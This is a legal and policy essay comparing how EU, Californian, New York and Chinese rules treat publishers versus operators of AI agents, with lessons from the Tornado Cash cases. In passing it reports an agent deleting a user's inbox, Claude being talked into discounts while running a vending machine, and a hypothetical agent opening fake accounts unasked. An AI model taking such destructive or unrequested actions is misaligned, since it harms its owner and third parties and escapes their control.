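The European Union, California and New York have enacted AI laws, but none regulates only those who run a system and leaves publication alone, as Howard would. The EU's AI Act covers both supply and use but exempts some open-source work. The California and New York laws apply to developers of very large models and count publishing a model's weights as deploying it. A Chinese draft guide is closer to Howard's line because it addresses the people who install and run agents, but it is not a statute.

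### Supply and use in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its drafters modelled much of it on European product-safety law, so its duties depend on how a product reaches people and what they use it for. Four definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* do most of the work:

- "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
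- "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or for one's own use.
- A "provider" develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name.
- A "deployer" uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

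Under the EU AI Act, publishing an AI system or model can count as placing it on the market even if it is free, but only if the activity is commercial. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines list a public hub or repository as one way to place a general-purpose model on the market, alongside an API or a cloud service. A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face to win customers for its paid services probably meets the commercial condition and a student who uploads a hobby project probably doesn't, but Article 3 leaves "commercial activity" undefined.

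Running a system can also make someone a provider, because "putting into service" includes using a system oneself. A firm that builds an agent only for its own staff may therefore have a provider's duties.

AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces Article 2(10), which exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The exemption covers only deployers, so Tom, who assembles an agent at home, might still be a provider because he has put a system into service for his own use. This will rarely matter, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

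### The exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as education or employment. Article 50 requires, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the Act's open-source exemption "surprisingly limited", partly because it does not cover systems that interact directly with people. The exemption therefore does not cover an agent that answers email or chats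 on WhatsApp.

The exemption also removes little, because the Act imposes few duties for systems outside all three exceptions. One of these is the duty to support AI literacy among staff, and a lone volunteer has no staff.

In July 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5 of the Act, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and apply to open-source systems too. The amendment, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), divides responsibility much as Buytaert proposes. A provider breaks a ban if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer breaks a ban only by using a system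 to make such material.

The condition about technical modification partly answers Howard's complaint that a developer cannot guarantee what strangers will do to its model. The provider has to expect that people will get round a weak filter, but not that they will rebuild the system. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph before an EU law's articles, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open-source. For instance, a provider that still controls its system through a website might monitor misuse.

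### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other people can build into their products. All providers of these models must write technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

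Article 53(2) exempts open models from both kinds of documentation but still requires the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Article 54(6) also exempts open-model developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this among the Act's four open-source exemptions.

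The licence condition excludes some models commonly called open. A recital that DATUREX reproduces allows a licence to require credit for the original provider and the same or comparable terms for later copies. Meta goes further by requiring very large companies to ask for separate permission, so Llama probably does not qualify. A publisher that adds an acceptable-use policy to discourage harm may also lose the exemption, while one that permits every use keeps it.

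Article 53(2) does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure Harris proposed. *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open-source licence are not enough to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations.

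*Regulating AI Agents* describes the main steps in a voluntary code of practice for developers of these models. Under the code, the developer has to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model with tools and as part of an agent, as well as on single questions, and independent evaluators play a key role. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back. It has to report the results to regulators by the time it places the model on the market.

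Europe already has a version of the pre-release testing that Amodei and MacCarthy want, and it applies to both open and closed models. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, whereas MacCarthy would leave that decision to a government examiner. Under the 2026 amendments, signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied.

The rules are much weaker for people who alter a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If they cannot estimate the original's computing power, the threshold, according to Freshfields, is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The developers who turned Qwen 2 into Dolphin would fall far below the threshold. This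 spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork, along with anyone who removes a model's safeguards with little computing power and republishes it.

### Components, and what counts as free

An agent framework without a model probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because it does not infer anything from its input until someone attaches a model. It is more likely to be a component. Article 25(4) requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. It exempts people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. *Recital 89*, reproduced by DATUREX, only encourages them to document their work.

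General-purpose models do not get this exemption. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines (hosted by PPC Land, 2025), this is because their providers have a particular responsibility. So many other products depend on these models, and the people who build those products need to understand what the models can do.

Article 53(2) excuses the developer of an open model from writing documentation for companies that build on it. Article 25(4), read literally, still requires the developer to have a written agreement with any of those companies that makes a high-risk system, although the developer may not know who has downloaded the weights. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching Article 25(4), so the Commission will need to explain how the two provisions apply together.

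The European Commission's *Recital 103* denies the open-source exemptions to components that people sell or "otherwise monetise", for example by selling technical support or offering a related software platform. Using personal data also counts as monetisation, unless it is only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting files in an open repository does not, and very small businesses can charge one another without losing the exemptions.

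Maya keeps her exemption if she only publishes her framework on GitHub, but might lose it if she sells support contracts to larger firms. If the OpenClaw foundation charges for its enterprise product, the free version might lose its exemption too. The recital does not mention donations, so OpenAI's gifts to the foundation probably don't affect the exemption on their own.

### The register and the new dates

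The Act also creates a public EU database of high-risk systems. A provider must register itself and its system there before placing it on the market or putting it into service. Article 49, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, extends this requirement to a provider that makes a system for one of the Annex III areas but concludes that it poses no significant risk. The 2026 amendments kept that requirement and shortened the form. Read literally, Article 2(12) may exempt open-source providers from registering these systems, because they are not classed as high-risk.

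Most deployers do not register. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only public authorities, EU bodies and those acting for them have to register their use of an Annex III system. The database therefore lists products, their suppliers and some public-sector users. A shop that received an agent's order for two hundred coats could not use it to find out whose agent it was.

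The amendments postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows:

- Since 2 August 2025, the rules on general-purpose models have applied.
- Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.
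- Since 2 December 2026, the new bans on intimate images and child abuse material have applied.
- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to systems in the Annex III areas.
- From 2 August 2028, they will apply to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption could last for years for a machine with fixed software, but it is likely to be shorter for an agent whose developers keep rewriting it.

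### One framework, two uses

Maya's duties under the Act depend on how she packages and releases her code. While she publishes her framework for free and sells nothing, she has almost none. She has probably not placed anything on the market, her framework is probably a component, and the open-source exemptions would protect her even if regulators saw it as a complete system. If she packaged it with a model, released it commercially and aimed it at people who want an agent to chat for them, Article 50 would require her to design it to disclose that it is a machine.

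A recruitment company, Lantern, combines Maya's framework with an open-weight model and sells an agent that ranks job applicants. Employment is one of the Annex III areas, so from December 2027 Lantern will be the provider of a high-risk system. It will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, meet standards of accuracy, robustness and security, have the system assessed, register it and report serious incidents. An employer that buys the agent will be a deployer and will have to follow Lantern's instructions and have someone competent oversee the agent. A city council using it to hire staff would also have to register that use, but a supermarket would not.

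Maya does not become responsible for Lantern's system. If her framework is a component, Article 25(4) exempts her from helping Lantern. If it counts as a system, Lantern replaces her as provider because Lantern changed the system's intended purpose. Under the amended Article 25(2), she would then have to give Lantern documentation, warn it about known failures and provide access for testing. She can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn her system into a high-risk one. For an open-source project, one sentence on its front page might be enough.

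That sentence may not protect a publisher whose other materials contradict it. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A framework that advertised a plugin for sorting CVs could therefore be high-risk from the start. If its publisher were also acting commercially, it would have a provider's duties and no open-source exemption.

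In a third case, nothing is sold or published. A café owner who already uses an agent for her email asks it to rank forty job applications. The exemption for personal use does not cover her, because she is using the agent for work. By giving it a high-risk purpose, she may have become its provider as well as its deployer. In that case the Act does regulate operation, but it gives someone who typed a single message duties written for companies that build such systems. Few people in her position will know they have these duties, and regulators are unlikely to find out about the use.

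### How well the Act fits agents

*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act's main problem with agents is that its rules fit them poorly. Most agents count as AI systems, but the drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each actor has a well-defined role. An agent's risks depend more on its tools and permissions, which can change every day.

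Accuracy can be harder to test in an agent than in a program that recognises faces. Regulators can check whether the program recognises a face correctly, but an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and there may be no single correct decision to compare with its own. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into large discounts. Testing the accuracy of its individual answers would have revealed little about whether it could run a shop.

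The risk categories also leave out much of what agents do. Even if the Act had covered Summer Yue's agent when it deleted her inbox, the high-risk rules would not have required an approval step or a log, because managing email is not an Annex III use. The agent could do irreversible damage, yet a simple tool that sorts CVs and cannot delete anything may face far more regulation.

The makers of an agent's tools may have no obligations under the Act. A developer whose plugin lets an agent send payments usually provides neither a model nor an AI system. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on contracts to get information from such suppliers, but Article 25(4) exempts open-source plugins from this rule. The rule does not apply to most agents anyway, because they are not high-risk.

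Regulators would also learn about problems late. Much of the reporting happens before a system reaches the market, and providers can usually update their risk assessments through periodic reports. They must report a serious incident only if they can establish that their system or model caused it, which is difficult when the cause is a combination of model, plugin and settings. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks. METR, a private group that mainly evaluates the dangers of frontier models acting as agents, employs 30 people for that alone.

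These criticisms support looking beyond models and systems to the permissions agents receive and the services they connect to, as the writers recommend. But product rules can still be useful for agents. Lantern's customers can ask for a product that has passed an assessment, and the applicants it ranks are better off if someone has tested the ranking. The Act works least well when the operator assembles the product and keeps changing it, as most OpenClaw users do.

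### Stewards in the Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to how open-source projects work. It sets security requirements for hardware and software on the European market and places the main duties on manufacturers. Here too, the rules depend on whether an activity is commercial. A recital quoted in *Open source and AI three European regulations three logics one ecosystem*, by the French consultancy inno3, states that publishing software in a public repository is not in itself a commercial activity. inno3 finds that this reassures volunteers but leaves it unclear whether sponsorship or indirect payment would make the activity commercial.

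The law creates a category with lighter obligations for organisations that are neither manufacturers nor casual volunteers. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained, systematic support for the development of particular open-source products and ensures their viability. The products must be intended for commercial activities, meaning that businesses are expected to use them.

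A steward must adopt a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and document it so that others can verify it. It must also cooperate with regulators and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It does not have to certify the software as a manufacturer would, and regulators cannot fine it for breaking the law. Most of the law applies from December 2027.

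OpenClaw's foundation fits this description well. If it sold a version of the software, it might become a manufacturer of that version. Maya and Ines, who publishes a fork, are individuals, so neither is a steward. Harbour, which sells a service based on the framework, would have to look at the rules for manufacturers.

This category fills part of the gap that Buytaert's table leaves for framework maintainers. A foundation can run a process for receiving reports, fixing flaws and warning users, even though it cannot inspect every fork. A security policy might also lead it to reconsider risky default settings. Because the law concerns cybersecurity, it would help with a flaw that lets strangers take over an agent, but not with an agent that misunderstands its owner and deletes the wrong messages.

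A project that is exempt under one European law may still have duties under another, so a company has to check each law separately. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on FOSS* (2024) collects the provisions on free and open-source software from several of these laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation after harm.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

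Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Howard had complained that the earlier bill left "deploy" undefined. SB 53 defines it as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

Publishing weights for download is therefore deployment in California, even if the developer never runs the model for anyone. The definition does not distinguish between a free download and paid access through an API, although Howard wanted legislators to separate the two. The law has no general exemption for open source.

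California imposes fairly mild duties on developers that deploy a new frontier model. They must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of their assessments. California does not require approval before release, so a developer that honestly discloses its assessment may still publish the weights. MacCarthy's proposal, by contrast, would ban a model that failed a test.

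SB 53 also covers some use of models that haven't been released. Large developers have to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and all frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state. Howard, who wanted internal use treated the same as any other use, would presumably support this part of the law.

Few developers reach SB 53's thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Meta and Alibaba easily exceed the revenue figure, but the law applies to their open models only if training used more than 10^26 operations. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish the basic report. Maya, Ines and the OpenClaw foundation have no duties under SB 53 because an agent framework involves no training.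 Tom and Harbour have none either, because they run models that other people trained.

New York's RAISE Act defined "deploy" more broadly when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The term covered a developer's own use of a frontier model as well as making it foreseeably available to others for use, modification or copying. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have blocked some releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments moved it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and an emphasis on disclosure. Making weights available for copying triggers duties under both versions. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

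New York has added a form of registration that requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about themselves with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This register covers a few big companies and, unlike the AI AGENT Act's register, does not cover someone who only operates an agent.

*Regulating AI Agents* contrasts both state laws with the EU's because the state laws' heaviest duties depend on characteristics of the developer rather than on a particular system's intended use. This avoids arguments about what an agent is for. The model still matters, however, since neither state law applies until someone trains one above the computing threshold. The paper objects that the state laws may miss dangerous agents from smaller organisations, including those that build a better framework for an existing model.

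### China's draft guide

In March 2026 China drafted a security guide for people who install and run agents like OpenClaw. Addressing these people makes sense for OpenClaw because its foundation is outside China. They also include people like Tom, whom the EU largely exempts and American state laws don't cover. But the draft guide is only advice, and it provides no way to find or stop an operator who doesn't follow it.

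The table compares the rules by what sets them off and who has to comply.

| Law | What triggers it | Who bears the duty | How it treats open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it for a high-risk purpose | Mainly the provider, with lighter duties for professional deployers | No exemption for the system, but publishers of open components need not assist its provider |
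| EU AI Act: bans and transparency | Supplying or using a system covered by Article 5 or 50 | Providers and deployers, with different duties | No exemption, though the corrective measures required under the new bans depend partly on how the provider released the system |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Placing a model on the market, including through a public repository | The model's provider | Less documentation if the licence and published information qualify |
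| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Placing a highly capable model on the market | The model's provider | No exemption |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Supplying software or hardware commercially, or giving sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use | Manufacturers and, more lightly, stewards | Non-commercial publication is outside the law, and stewards face no fines |
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a frontier model, which includes publishing its weights, plus some internal use | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No general exemption, but smaller models and agent frameworks fall outside |
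| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing or deploying a frontier model, which includes making it available for copying | Mainly large frontier developers | No general exemption, but smaller models and agent frameworks fall outside |
| China's draft guide of March 2026 | Installing or running an OpenClaw-type agent | Nobody is bound, but it advises installers and operators | Advice concerns installation and operation rather than publication |

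## Cases in which publishing shades into operating

A law that gives publishers and operators different duties needs a way to tell them apart, and projects usually do more than post files. Suppose Maya, who maintains an agent framework on GitHub and runs no agents herself, adds seven things to her project over a year. Each gives her, or appears to give her, some control over other people's agents.

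### Seven additions to a published framework

A developer who publishes an agent may also host a demonstration on her website, where visitors can have the agent work on a task for ten minutes. It runs on her server and uses a model she pays for. She chooses its tools, can read its logs and can switch it off, so she is its operator and should have an operator's duties. Those duties may be light if the agent can only use a pretend mailbox, since it can hardly hurt anyone, but an agent that can reach the open internet could help a visitor attack a stranger's website. Running the demonstration is no reason to hold her responsible for the copies people download, because it gives her no control over them.

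Next, the framework begins to update itself every night, when Tom's copy installs whatever version it finds on Maya's server. Maya cannot see what Tom's agent does, but she can change its behavior overnight, along with that of every other copy that accepts her updates. Anyone who steals the key she uses to sign updates could do the same. This is a good reason to require Maya to guard the key and test each update, but not to hold her responsible for the tasks Tom sets. If lawmakers treated updating as operating, her safest legal choice would be to stop sending security fixes.

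Maya then ships a version whose sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, as OpenClaw's is. She can't control the settings of a downloaded copy, but many people will keep her defaults, much as they keep a manufacturer's design. The law could require her to make the default permissions narrow, or to explain wide ones plainly, without treating her as the operator of anyone's agent. If Ines changes the defaults in her fork, Ines is responsible for that version.

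A plugin registry, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub, is a site where other programmers upload extensions for the agent. As the person running one, Maya can remove a plugin that steals passwords and ban its author, but she can't disable copies already installed unless the framework regularly checks a list of blocked plugins. She should have to act on credible reports and warn users, because nobody else can do so for everyone at once. A duty to inspect every plugin in depth would probably force a volunteer to close their registry, and people would then get their plugins from places with no checks.

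Maya's fifth addition is a button that runs a script to install the agent in the cloud with one click. If the script sets up a server in Tom's own account with a cloud company, her part ends when the script finishes, though she is responsible for what it does, such as leaving the agent's control page open to the internet. If the server is in Maya's account and Tom pays her every month, she has become a hosting company like Harbour. Tom may not notice the difference, so a regulator would have to ask who can log in to the server and delete it.

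Selling support for an agent doesn't necessarily give Maya control over it. A customer who emails her a question and gets an answer still runs the agent. If she logs in to the customer's system and changes its permissions, she shares control for as long as she has access, and she should be responsible for the changes she makes. Support requests can also give her reason to wonder what the agent is for, as when a customer asks how to send 40,000 emails without tripping a spam filter.

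Finally, Maya builds a command server. Every copy contacts it for instructions and stops working without it. Of the seven additions, this gives her the most power over agents on other people's machines. She can stop all of them or just one, so it is reasonable to require her to secure the server and to cut off an agent that she knows is doing serious harm. Her power is weaker if Tom can point his copy at a different server by editing one line. The vendor of a closed model already has similar power over the agents that use it.

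At the end of the year, Maya operates a demonstration, a registry and a command server, supplies updates and a script, and has published some code. Calling her only a publisher would give her too few duties, and calling her only an operator would give her too many.

### The Treasury's 2019 guidance on software that moves money

American regulators faced the same difficulty with cryptocurrency, digital money whose movements many computers record on a shared ledger called the blockchain. A money transmitter, which accepts money from one person and passes it to another person or place, must register with the US Treasury, check its customers and report suspicious transactions. In May 2019 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published guidance on which cryptocurrency businesses these rules cover.

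According to FinCEN, someone who accepts customers' coins, mixes them to hide where they came from and sends them on is a money transmitter, but someone who publishes a program that lets people mix their own coins is not, because supplying a tool is trade, not money transmission. FinCEN reasoned similarly that writing a program that runs on a blockchain does not make the developer a money transmitter, even if the program's purpose is financial. Anyone who uses or deploys the program to transmit money does become one, including the developer.

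For wallets, which hold the secret keys people need to spend their coins, the guidance depends on four questions:

- Who owns the money?
- Where is it stored?
- Does the owner deal directly with the payment system?
- Does the go-between have total independent control over the money?

The same questions apply to an agent, with a mailbox password in place of the money. Harbour stores its customers' passwords on its own machines and could use them without asking anyone, whereas Tom's password stays on his own computer, where Maya cannot access it. The guidance also classifies activities rather than people, so a developer can supply software in one part of a project and transmit money in another.

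A harder open question is how to treat a developer who publishes a program that moves money by itself, with no company as an intermediary, and then keeps working on everything around it.

### Tornado Cash and the code nobody could change

Roman Storm and other developers put Tornado Cash, a mixer, on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. A user deposits, for example, 100 ether in a shared pool, receives a password and later withdraws 100 ether to a different wallet. If the pool had only one user, anybody could match the deposit to the withdrawal, but with thousands of users, matching them becomes very hard. One man used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. The Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea, used it to launder stolen money.

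The program consists of smart contracts, code that runs automatically on the blockchain. At first the developers could change the contracts that ran the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove those contracts. Other parts could still be changed, including a registry of relayers, middlemen who pay users' transaction fees to make withdrawals harder to trace.

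In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash and barred Americans from dealing with it. The office later explained that people could still interact with the open-source code, but not with Tornado Cash's pools. Although this distinguished publication from operation, six users sued over the sanctions.

On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the president block foreigners' "property", and Willett (2024), writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own. He held that nobody could own the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could alter them or keep others from using them. He rejected the lower court's comparison to a vending machine because a machine's owner can restock it or unplug it, whereas the developers of Tornado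 Cash could not stop North Korea from using the pools even if they wanted to. He also called the contracts a tool for providing a service, not a service in themselves, since they involve no human effort and run only when a user prompts them.

The ruling was narrow. It interpreted one word in a 1977 law, left Congress to fill the gap, and did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction the changeable contracts. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, the court's reasoning seems not to apply where a project keeps some control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) similarly warned that developers who keep the power to upgrade code may bring it back within reach of sanctions. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025.

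Tom can stop his copy of Maya's agent framework by unplugging his machine, even though Maya no longer controls that copy. Nobody can stop a smart contract, because it keeps running on a network of thousands of computers. *Van Loon* is therefore a better argument against sanctioning Maya's published code than against regulating the people who run it.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Unlike the sanctions case, which was about code, the criminal case concerns what Storm did with the code and around it. Prosecutors in New York charged him with separate conspiracies to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges and rejected his free-speech argument. Storm had also objected that he never controlled users' funds, but Failla held that the criminal law requires only some role in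 transferring the money, as Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* explains. L33tz's *Tornado Cash* reported her view that even businesses that never hold customers' money can fall under the rules. Coin Center, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting Storm, called the decision a dangerous precedent in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*.

Failla's reading is much broader than FinCEN's guidance. Maya's framework plays some role in every action that every copy takes, so a test based only on her role would cover everyone who publishes useful software.

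In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, issued a memo meant to curb prosecutions of people who build mixers. The next month prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register, according to Law360's *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (2025), but kept the claim that he had transmitted money he knew to be criminal.

On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. According to prosecutors in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he and his partners paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profit. Prosecutors also say that criminals moved over $1 billion through the service, and that Storm carried on after the FBI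 had publicly blamed Lazarus for one of the thefts. The law firm Venable (2025) attributes the split verdict to the difficulty of proving intent, since the laundering and sanctions evasion counts require more proof of intent than the money transmitting count does.

Storm asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. In his motion, which the DeFi Education Fund (2026) quotes, he argues that failing to stop wrongdoing is not the same as agreeing to help with it. At a hearing in April 2026, his lawyers relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court copyright case about an internet provider, to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. Prosecutors replied that the two cases had nothing in common, because Storm had deployed, maintained and updated the software while collecting millions in fees (Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in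 court*).

Judge Failla asked the prosecutor, Ben Arad, whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about merely maintaining it, he suggested that it was, because every honest user who joins a pool makes the criminals in it harder to trace. She replied, "You were doing better before you started talking," according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*. Many of her other questions were about whether pushing software updates could be a crime, but she warned both sides not to guess her decision from her questions.

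The judge had still not ruled by late August, when she moved the retrial on the two undecided counts to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). As of 5 December, that date still stood and Storm had received no pardon, according to Stone's *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* (2026). His co-founder Alexey Pertsev is appealing a five-year sentence in the Netherlands. So far, the most relevant American case has produced a conviction but no settled rule about maintenance or updates.

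Courts have less trouble with someone who plainly runs a service. In September 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that took in its customers' coins. The court considered whether prosecutors had tried him in the right place and whether the forensic evidence tied him to the service (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

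### The stalled bill in Congress

Congress could settle part of the dispute through the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025. The House text includes an older proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, under which developers who cannot control users' money would not count as money transmitters. This would create the kind of control test that Failla declined to read into the criminal law.

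Republican senators changed the CLARITY Act's provisions on decentralised finance (financial software that works without a bank or broker) a few days before the first Senate vote. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) explained that the bill needed 60 votes to proceed and that many Democrats first wanted stronger ethics rules on President Trump's crypto interests. The motion failed on 15 September, which NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) called a stinging defeat. The tally was 49 to 50, and the bill was still awaiting action in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Much of the dispute was about the president's businesses, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on software developers.

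### Four tests for an agent framework

The money cases suggest four ways to decide when a publisher has become an operator: continuing control, access to other people's money or credentials, profit, and knowledge of unlawful use. These lead to different conclusions about Maya's additions.

| What Maya adds | Can she change or stop agents already running? | Can she use people's credentials? | Does it earn money? | What misuse can she see? |
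|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted demonstration | Yes, those on her server | Only what visitors type in | Rarely | Nearly all of it |
| Automatic updates | Yes, wherever a copy accepts them | Not normally, but a malicious update could steal them | Rarely | Almost none |
| Unsafe default permissions | No | No | No | None |
| Plugin registry | Only if copies check a list of blocked plugins | No, though a plugin might | Sometimes | What people report about plugins |
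| One-click installation in Tom's account | No | No | Sometimes, through referral fees | None |
| Paid support | Only while she can log in | Only while she can log in | Yes | Whatever customers reveal |
| Command server | Yes | It can tell an agent to use them | Sometimes | Possibly every task |

Continuing control is the most natural test, because it makes no sense to order someone to stop an agent she cannot reach. But a developer can escape this test by giving up control. The Tornado Cash team did so in 2020, and afterwards nobody could shut North Korea out of the pools. Maya could remove her update system and her list of blocked plugins, which would make everyone who uses her framework less safe. A legislature can reduce the incentive to give up control by keeping the duties that come with updates small, and by judging that decision on what the developer should have foreseen at the time,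 as Buytaert would judge a decision to release a model.

Access to credentials is easier for a regulator to check, and it is a fairly good guide to danger, because an agent can do little harm in a mailbox it cannot open. Under this test, Harbour is an operator in 20,000 cases and Maya usually isn't one. But a test that covered only those who store credentials would miss Maya's command server, which can send Tom's agent a command to use his password even though the password never leaves his computer. The test should therefore also cover anyone who can direct the use of a credential.

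Profit alone is a poor test of whether publishing has become operating. A free hosting service can expose as many mailboxes as a paid one, and a consultant who answers questions for a fee may control nothing. Storm's fees mattered at trial because, on the prosecution's account, his income grew with the criminal money he knew was passing through. In a framework, money is more useful for deciding how demanding a duty can be. A company with paying customers can afford an outside security review that Maya perhaps cannot.

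A publisher's knowledge of misuse matters only if it is specific and she can act on it. Maya surely knows that somebody uses her code for fraud, and browser makers know the same about their products. Her position is much worse if a bank writes to her that a named plugin on her registry is emptying accounts and she leaves it there, because she knows about a particular harm and could easily end it by removing the plugin. But if the bank complained about a downloaded copy of the framework, she could do little except stop publishing. A rule based on knowledge alone would also reward publishers who avoid learning about misuse. Requiring a registry to have an address for complaints, and someone who reads them, would make that harder.

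Control and access to credentials are therefore better tests of whether Maya is operating something than knowledge or profit are. If she is, her knowledge affects what she must do, and her profit affects how much the law can require of her.

### Decisions that neither publisher nor user made

All four tests arose from software that does exactly what its code specifies. A Tornado Cash pool takes a deposit, checks a password and pays out. If a thief launders money through it, the thief chose to, and a court can ask whether the developer knowingly helped. An AI agent, however, may do something unlawful that nobody chose. Suppose Tom asks for cheap concert tickets, and his agent opens thirty accounts under invented names to get round the seller's limit. Tom didn't ask for the fake accounts, and Maya didn't program the agent to open them. Maya hasn't assisted a wrongdoer, so a test of whether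 she knew about someone's unlawful use can't apply until the agent has done this at least once and somebody has noticed.

Willett's distinction between a tool and a service also fits agents badly. He relied partly on the fact that the contracts run only when a user prompts them. An OpenClaw agent runs on a timer, so it may act on a stranger's email while its owner is asleep.

Outsiders can also see less of what an AI agent does. Every payment into and out of Tornado Cash is on a public ledger, so investigators could follow stolen funds to the pools and Storm could learn of them. Only Tom, and perhaps the company that supplies his model, can see what his agent did last night.

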